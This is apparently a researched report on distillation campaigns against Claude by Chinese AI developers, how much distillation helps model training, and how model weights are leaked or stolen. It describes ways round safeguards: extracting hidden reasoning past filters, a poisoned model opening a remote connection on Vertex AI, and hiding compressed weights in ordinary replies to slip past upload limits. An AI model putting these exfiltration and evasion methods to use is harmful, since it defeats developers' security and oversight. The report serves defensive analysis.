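Investigators therefore look for what accounts have in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times, which suggested to Anthropic that one operator was spreading the work among them. Once investigators have linked the accounts, they can examine the combined traffic. Twenty-six coding questions from one customer are unremarkable, but 640,000 a day from linked accounts, all drawing on the same few skills, are hard to explain as ordinary use.

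Banning the accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation using them and act against those accounts together. It can also require suspicious customers to prove their identity.

A copier can avoid this kind of detection by dividing the work among several providers, so that each sees only part of it. The agencies recommend that AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see. The agencies also list warning signs in individual accounts, such as maximum use from the first day or far more use than a subscription normally involves. They also recommend altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, but this creates other problems.

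Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reported early evidence that distillers were harvesting 90 to 99% less data because of new defences. The figure refers to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It can only cover distillers that Anthropic has recognised.

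*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the defences in more detail. New API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation, a common way of extracting hidden reasoning. Automatic filters block other attempts to extract this reasoning and wrongly block fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. It says turning away distillers cost it meaningful revenue, since they had been paying for trillions of tokens.

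### Tracing the traffic to a company

Identifying who is behind a group of linked accounts takes further evidence. For the February disclosure, Anthropic relied on IP addresses, technical details of the servers, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity, and metadata (the information that accompanies a request). It used the metadata to trace activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek and to find matches with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

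In MiniMax's case, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Timing alone is weak evidence, because many customers switch to a new model as soon as it appears. Metadata that points to a named employee is much stronger. Knowing which reseller a customer used does little to identify the customer, because some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's.

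SCSP labels Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Outsiders cannot examine the logs, but they can read what Chinese researchers publish. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published on 17 November, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

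In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a similar project in which they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had also trained models on output from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

These papers confirm from the Chinese side that developers there, including Alibaba, train on American models' answers. But the only dataset whose size Reuters gives contains thousands of examples, and the papers are no evidence of fake accounts or of campaigns with millions of exchanges.

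### Problems in the joint advisory

Some of the advisory's claims conflict with public release dates. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Most of the listed models came out later, so they could not have contributed to the original R1 or V3. These include Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time, and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini.

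DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant these. That would explain some of the later teacher models, but not GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the middle of 2025, when the distillation had supposedly ended. The list may include every American model that DeepSeek used over a longer period, wrongly attached to its two best-known products. It is therefore poor evidence about how DeepSeek made R1.

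The entry for Moonshot has smaller problems. Its list of distilled models includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could have run it without an account. The agencies also say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time. But Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving models of that class or above, and it described the attempt on Fable as Zhipu's.

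This means the advisory's lists of models need checking before anyone relies on them. It doesn't refute the broader accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had made separately and in more detail.

The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese government, which they say was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. The agencies make a bolder claim about the six companies, inferring from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of their development work. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one of several factors.

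### The Chinese replies

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them, and Alibaba did not immediately reply to Freifeld in June. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment.

Chinese officials have responded more forcefully. The embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 9 September China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory as groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) added in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, that the agencies had provided no evidence.

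The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard. In July it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. The American agencies' complaint is about fake accounts and evaded restrictions, which a general defence of the technique doesn't address.

In private, Chinese officials seem to have been somewhat more flexible. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the collecting could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but was open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

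## How much distillation gave DeepSeek and Kimi

Anthropic's records document Chinese companies collecting Claude's answers in bulk, but they don't measure how much better those companies' own models became. The American security agencies treat distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. Several people who follow or build open-weight models think it helps much less.

### Where a teacher's answers enter training

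Developers build a reasoning model such as R1 in three main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but not the habit of answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to predict each next token in worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and is trained on the scores its attempts receive.

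Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a teacher model's answers matter most in supervised fine-tuning. Developers also use them in mid-training, a late part of pre-training in which they already mix in worked answers. Fine-tuning sets have typically held around a million prompts, and Lambert says that finding good prompts is now often harder than getting good answers to them. Because the student model learns to reproduce the answers token by token, it also picks up the teacher's phrasing. Lambert says this is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude.

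Reinforcement learning depends on the student's own attempts, so a teacher's stored answers can't replace them, but fine-tuning on those answers first can help the student succeed more often. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 15%, and when they all fail there is nothing to reinforce. If fine-tuning on a teacher's worked answers raises the success rate to 20%, the chance of at least one success rises to 97%. A developer without a teacher can sample many more attempts and fine-tune on the few correct ones, but this takes more computing power.

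Moonshot put Kimi K3 through all of these stages. Third-party notes on the company's technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, list supervised fine-tuning, then nine specialist models trained by reinforcement learning, then "multi-teacher on-policy distillation" to combine them. The teachers were Moonshot's own specialists. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the reinforcement learning used 51 million sandboxes, temporary virtual computers where the model can try things out. Any answers harvested for fine-tuning were therefore used near the start of a long process.

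### What students picked up in experiments

The first cheap imitations of ChatGPT seemed to show that a model could match the one it copied for a few hundred dollars. In *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500. They then spent under $100 on computing to fine-tune Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

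In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Paid raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters easily missed their factual errors. Using a better base model helped far more than adding imitation data. Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task did work, which fits the later campaigns' focus on single skills.

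Training on written-out reasoning produced larger gains. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models, and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Fine-tuning on these raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 8 of the 30 problems to 15, or to 17 when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 examples gave a score of 16. A thousand examples can't teach much new mathematics, so they probably drew out ability that the model already had. Google later hid Gemini's full reasoning, which Interconnects attributes to fear of distillation.

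Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to assemble such examples for *OpenThoughts* (2025). A 7-billion-parameter student trained on their final set of 1.2 million examples scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points more than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The teacher was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which produced better students than R1 did, even though R1 itself scored higher.

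Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, found the same mismatch across many models. Eleven teacher models each wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned five base models on each teacher's solutions and repeated the training three times for each of the 55 pairs. The table gives some of the average scores, in percent, on four mathematics tests.

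| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student: Qwen-3-14B | Student: Qwen-2.5-7B | Student: LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 27.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 35.2 | 14.5 |

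OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B outscored QwQ-32B, yet the students trained on its solutions scored about 11 or 12 points lower than QwQ-32B's students. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was roughly as effective a teacher as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The choice of student mattered at least as much. Training on R1's solutions brought LLaMA-3.1-8B to only 28%, but the slightly smaller Qwen-2.5-7B to 47%. None of the 55 students matched its teacher.

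Yang and colleagues could largely predict a student's score from how well the teacher's solutions suited the student. For each token in a solution, they took the probability p that the student gave it and its rank among the student's predictions. They then divided the average rank by the average surprisal, −log p. A low ratio indicates a good match, as three single tokens illustrate.

| Student's probability for the token | Rank | Surprisal | Ratio |
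|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 6.9 | 7.2 |

The student already assigns the first token a high probability and so learns little from it, while the last is so unfamiliar that the student has difficulty learning from it. The middle token is new but learnable. Across the five students, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with final performance. A company that collects answers from the strongest available model may therefore get worse training data than it would from a smaller model. However, these students had at most 14 billion parameters, and the experiment stopped after fine-tuning.

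Even when the teacher is a reasoning model, a student can still learn its style better than its accuracy. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 401 news summaries and labels from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Three AI judges then scored summaries of 93 other articles. Fine-tuning closed 58% of the original gap between the student's and teacher's scores overall, including 92% of the gap for length but only 12% for faithfulness to the article.

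Chaganti also trained students on a teacher of the same size that didn't reason, and these students wrote summaries no better than the untrained model's. The training data for all the students included only the teachers' final answers. If this result holds beyond one small study, a reasoning model's answers have some value to a copier even when the developer hides the reasoning.

### DeepSeek's experiment without a teacher

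The best evidence that a developer can do without harvested reasoning comes from R1-Zero, an experimental model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained its base model, V3, with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without supervised fine-tuning first. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It learned to write long chains of reasoning and recheck its steps because attempts that did so succeeded more often. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples.

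R1-Zero may still have been influenced by American models. DeepSeek later acknowledged that some web pages in V3's pre-training data contained answers written by OpenAI models, though it said it had not included them deliberately. The experiment shows that a strong base model can learn to reason without a special set of traces, but not how the same model would have done if its pre-training text had contained no chatbot answers.

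DeepSeek's paper also shows that distillation from a strong teacher improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model much more than the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek tried. The model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The teacher was DeepSeek's own model, so the result doesn't show how much R1 gained from OpenAI's models.

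Anthropic's counts also leave unclear how much DeepSeek gained from distillation. In February 2026, Interconnects judged that the 150,000 exchanges then attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on its next model. Anthropic's later count for two weeks of July is about 80 times as large, so the earlier judgement no longer covers DeepSeek's newest work. The July traffic came a year and a half too late to help R1.

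### Whether Fable 5 helped to train Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in their September advisory and said Moonshot had used the distilled data to train K3.

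Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." According to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), Xian counted from 1 July, when Fable 5 became publicly available, to 15 July, the date Xian gave for K3's launch.

Xian left out an earlier release of Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company first released the model on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June when the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and described it as competitive with Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). It published the weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

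Before K3's launch, Fable 5 was available for about 18 days over a 37-day period. Moonshot could not have pre-trained a model of K3's size on Fable 5's answers in that time. It could have fine-tuned a nearly finished model on them, or saved answers from June for use in July. But K3's fine-tuning came before nine rounds of specialist training and the step that combined the results, which left little time to train on Fable 5's answers. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3, though it could help later models.

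Moonshot AI had access to some of Fable's answers. *Kimi K3* (2026), its launch announcement, includes new test results for Fable 5, at least some of them from a third party. Testing a rival's model is routine and doesn't prove that anyone trained on its answers. Anthropic had equipped Fable 5 with software to detect distillation. It explained at the June launch that when a request looked suspicious, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Some of the answers copiers collected may therefore have come from Opus.

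A contribution from older Claude models is much more plausible. Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot began in February, months before Fable 5 came out, and Xian's rebuttal doesn't address the older models.

### How large the benefit could be

The agencies say that companies that distil on an industrial scale develop models faster and spend less on training. But the scale of a campaign is a poor measure of how much it helps. In the *s1* experiment, a model trained on 59,000 examples solved only one more problem than a model trained on 1,000 well-chosen ones.

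The newsletter Interconnects estimated from the February counts that Moonshot and MiniMax had together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, by comparison, had about 20 billion tokens. Interconnects said 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model after pre-training, but expressed doubt that distillation was a crucial factor.

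Lambert expects the effect to keep shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. The technology writer Ben Thompson has argued that distillation is instead becoming more important, because the strongest models can grade a student model's attempts. In *Open models recap*, a July podcast by Lambert and Brand, Lambert objected that having Fable 5 grade every attempt would be too slow and expensive, since a large training run involves millions of them. He cited one run that used perhaps 20 to 40 million.

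Cost alone doesn't rule out Thompson's theory. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, reading 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each would cost $15 million. Shared subscriptions would lower the bill, and a cheaper Claude model could do the grading. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, which is about as many as one such run would need, though not all of them were necessarily for grading. Lambert also objects that a grader built for the task might work just as well and wouldn't delay training, and this may be the more serious objection.

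Lambert concedes that a few samples from a leading American model can save a Chinese developer several months in a field where it is weak. The example is CritPt, a set of physics problems on which American models were far ahead. A developer could gather some problems, fine-tune on a leading model's solutions, and then continue training with reinforcement learning.

Harvested answers also make up for a shortage of data. The newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, says that China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay engineers and consultants to label and evaluate data for AI companies. It expects that losing access to Claude would be a temporary setback, because Chinese suppliers could fill the gap. It also supposed that independent companies such as Moonshot distil mainly because they lack the data of a large technology group. But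 Alibaba is a large technology group, and Anthropic has attributed more exchanges to it than to any other company.

Developers no longer need a closed American model as a teacher. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, says the models' fine-tuning data came primarily from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Lambert and Brand argue that if distillation explained K3's quality, other companies could easily match K3 by training on its answers, but they don't expect fine-tuning alone to achieve that.

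### Why similar scores don't settle the question

K3 came close to Fable 5 or beat it on several tests. Moonshot AI published the scores below in its launch announcement, where it also said that K3 trailed both American models overall.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
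| FrontierSWE (programming) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

K3's scores might well approach Claude's if it had trained on a great deal of Claude's output, but they might equally do so if Moonshot had used similar public data, methods and practice problems, as rival developers commonly do. Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, from competing American companies, score within two points of each other on GPQA-Diamond. Some score gaps also reflect differences in testing, since the models ran in different software and Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests Fable 5 refused.

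Even if Kimi scored higher than Claude, Moonshot could still have distilled Claude, because reinforcement learning can make a student model better than its teacher. A model that calls itself Claude has probably trained on some text from Claude, but a small amount of text could cause that without improving the model's abilities.

Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, said the effect of distillation could be measured by changing only the teacher and keeping pre-training and the later stages the same. Moonshot could fine-tune two copies of the same pre-trained K3 on the same prompts, one with answers from Claude and the other with answers from an older open-weight model. A third copy could learn from the base model's own correct attempts. All three would then go through identical reinforcement learning, with several runs of each to allow for chance.

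The result after reinforcement learning would matter more than the result before it. If the copy that learned from Claude kept its lead, Claude's answers would have added a lasting ability. If the others caught up, the extra computing power they needed would show how much Claude's answers had saved. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a study, because the company would have to reveal how it extracted the reasoning.

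Anthropic's tighter defences, announced in October, provide a rougher test. If Claude's reasoning was essential to the accused companies, their next models should fall further behind. But in the meantime they may distill other models, buy more data or obtain more chips, and any of these could hide the effect of losing Claude.

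## Stolen and leaked model files

Anyone who obtains a stolen or leaked weights file has the original model, rather than the imitation that distillation produces. In the two best-known cases, the developers themselves had sent the file to outsiders.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers, whom it approved case by case, according to the security news site CyberScoop. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread by torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders also pass the file on, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Someone also asked Meta to add the torrent link to the model's code page.

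A Meta spokesperson responded that the company aims to share its models with researchers to help evaluate them. Meta continued releasing weights after the leak, and in July 2023 it published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Meanwhile, researchers who followed Meta's terms were worse off than those who ignored them. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked copy anyway. The Stanford team that built Alpaca on LLaMA was withholding Alpaca's weights while it discussed releasing them with Meta.

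The second leak came from a customer. Around 28 January 2024, a user called miqudev uploaded a model named Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An anonymous user posted the link on 4chan the same day, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In most of users' early tests, Miqu did at least as well as Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French company Mistral. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 beat it.

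Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that the model was his company's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 so the company could start working with a few customers quickly. The customer's copy was watermarked and quantised (stored at lower precision).

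Mensch responded mildly in public, proposing an edit to the leaked model's Hugging Face page titled *Might consider attribution*. Some users replied with jokes, one asked him to release the whole model now that it was out, and another objected that the model was stolen. A watermark may help a developer find out which customer leaked a file, but it doesn't stop the file from working.

Both files were already outside their developers' control when they leaked, so no break-in was needed, and neither developer could get its file back. RAND cites the two cases as evidence that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had "irreversibly leaked". Anyone who gives customers a model file takes the same risk, including companies that put models on phones.

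### An engineer at Google and a flaw in its cloud

The best-documented insider case at a leading AI company involved confidential documents, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. When he began, a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The documents described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, and included designs for Google's own chips.

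A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had acted for the benefit of China. On 20 August, the judge let the trade-secret convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)).

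On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network and that Ding is appealing against the conviction.

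The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), though it went on for about 11 months. Ding's documents could help a company build the systems that train a model, but they are not a model that anyone can run. In its 2026 follow-up study, RAND says this kind of knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across many people and places.

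An outsider can sometimes reach model files through the platform that hosts them. Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models. One flaw let a user with permission to run training jobs gain much wider access to a project's data. The other let an attacker use a malicious model to copy other models in the same project.

To test the second flaw, the researchers altered the software packaged with a harmless model so that it opened a remote connection when Vertex AI ran the model. The connection logged them in as one of the platform's automatic accounts. This account had read-only access, which included the other models running in the same project. An attacker could do the same by uploading a poisoned model to a public site and waiting for someone at the target company to try it.

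The researchers also copied adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that hold what a large language model learned from a customer's fine-tuning. Google had disabled the export button for these models, but the account could read the storage where the adapters were kept. An adapter is useful only with the model it was made for, and the researchers do not report reaching the weights of Google's own models. They ran the attack in a project they had set up themselves, and Google has fixed both flaws.

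### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model

Apart from the two leaks, no theft of a leading AI company's weights appears to be publicly known as of early December 2026.

This is weak evidence that none has happened. LLaMA and Miqu became known because someone posted them for everyone to use. A state or competitor that stole a model for its own use would want to keep quiet, and nothing would be missing, because the developer would still have its own copy. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

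### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups. The methods range from exploiting outdated software and guessing passwords to bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' products and military takeover. They also include model extraction and distillation. Nearly all of them have been used against real computer systems, though not necessarily against AI companies.

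The experts rated how feasible each method would be for attackers at each of RAND's five levels of resources. They judged eight of the methods likely to be feasible only for states. Others use cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong protection against one method does little against another. A company with excellent network security may still lose its weights because an attacker bribes an employee or finds a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server.

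RAND then defined five security levels, one for each step of the attacker scale. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Login with a second factor, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
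| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, protected processors |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights cut off from all outside networks, except those in use for customers |

Level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. RAND described level 5 as "currently not possible" in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on no more than a few dozen.

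Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published in May with the release of Claude Opus 4, sets out a standard from the company's own scale, which is separate from RAND's. The standard is meant to protect model weights against criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic.

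Anthropic's security standard doesn't cover "sophisticated" insiders, meaning any employee who has or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who needs access to the weights themselves must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. But the company doesn't claim that this would stop a determined insider. The standard therefore resembles RAND's level 3 for outside attackers and falls short of it for insiders.

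There is less evidence about other companies. In its 2026 study, RAND said only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels.

### Limits on outgoing data

A model's size makes it slow to steal over a network. A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, which take about 2.2 hours to send at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 93 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second.

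| File | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pages of plain text | 6 megabytes | 0.05 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Llama 70B | 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| One trillion weights of one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 3.5 hours | 144 days |

Because model weights are large files, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold them. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, suggested that a strict enough limit might protect the weights even from an intruder who fully controls those servers. If the only cable out carries at most 100 gigabytes a day, copying out a one-terabyte model takes at least ten days. The limit has to be enforced by equipment that the intruder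 doesn't control. It doesn't protect documents like Ding's, which are tiny by comparison, or stop someone from walking out with a drive.

Anthropic had introduced preliminary limits of this kind by May 2025. According to the company's announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, its security systems can also detect and block unusual outgoing traffic. Anthropic expected to tighten the limits until it would be very difficult for an intruder to steal the weights unnoticed.

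A limit on how much data can leave a data centre can't be lower than the amount customers need to receive. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a large developer's data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day, and that leading models' weights take up about the same amount of space. A limit just above normal traffic could therefore let a thief copy out a whole model in about a day. If the developer compressed replies to a tenth of their size before sending them, it could set the limit ten times lower without affecting customers.

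This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some said the limits were extremely useful and need not inconvenience customers, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

An intruder who used up the whole allowance would cut off the customers and give himself away. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, therefore consider an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary replies to fake accounts, for example through slight variations in the choice of words. They calculate the number of days this takes as

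T = M × c / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the amount of data each account receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data.

In one example, a model has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes in total. An intruder has 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and can hide the weights in a tenth of that data. This allows the intruder to extract 600 megabytes a day, so copying the full model takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing the model to 1/32 of its size cuts this to 188 days.

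Brown and colleagues also assume that the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. The chance that the theft goes unnoticed for the whole period is then 0.999 raised to the power of the number of days. The table gives the results for three kinds of service.

| What each account receives per day | Time for the full model | Time after compression | Chance of escaping notice, full model | Chance after compression |
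|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Adding one image per day helps the intruder more than compressing the weights, because an image file is about 50 times as large as ten pages of text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model separate from those that send out images and speech. The results depend heavily on the detection rate, which is a guess. If the developer had a 1% chance of noticing each day, the intruder's chance of getting the compressed model out through text alone would fall from 83% to 15%.

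### How far a thief can compress the weights

Developers' compressed models have to run quickly, but a thief needs only a file small enough to send and can spend time repairing it afterwards. Brown and colleagues divided a model's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a list of typical patterns. Identifying one pattern in a list of 65,536 takes 16 bits, so a group of 16 weights shrinks to one bit per weight. They stored corrections for the remaining errors in the same way. After unpacking the model, they trained it further to restore its performance.

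This worked well on a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of the original size, the repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original and about 25% for guessing. The repair used a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the number used in the model's original training.

The score of a larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, fell much more, from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, although the researchers used only 50 million tokens to repair it. They suggest that very large models might shrink 100-fold or more, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals in a 70-billion-parameter model. They did not test how well that model worked after compression.

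Compression also helps a thief less when the developer has already compressed the model. Kimi K3's published file uses about four and a half bits per weight, so reducing it to 1.15 bits would make it about four times smaller. With transfers limited to one megabit per second, copying it would take 37 days instead of 144.

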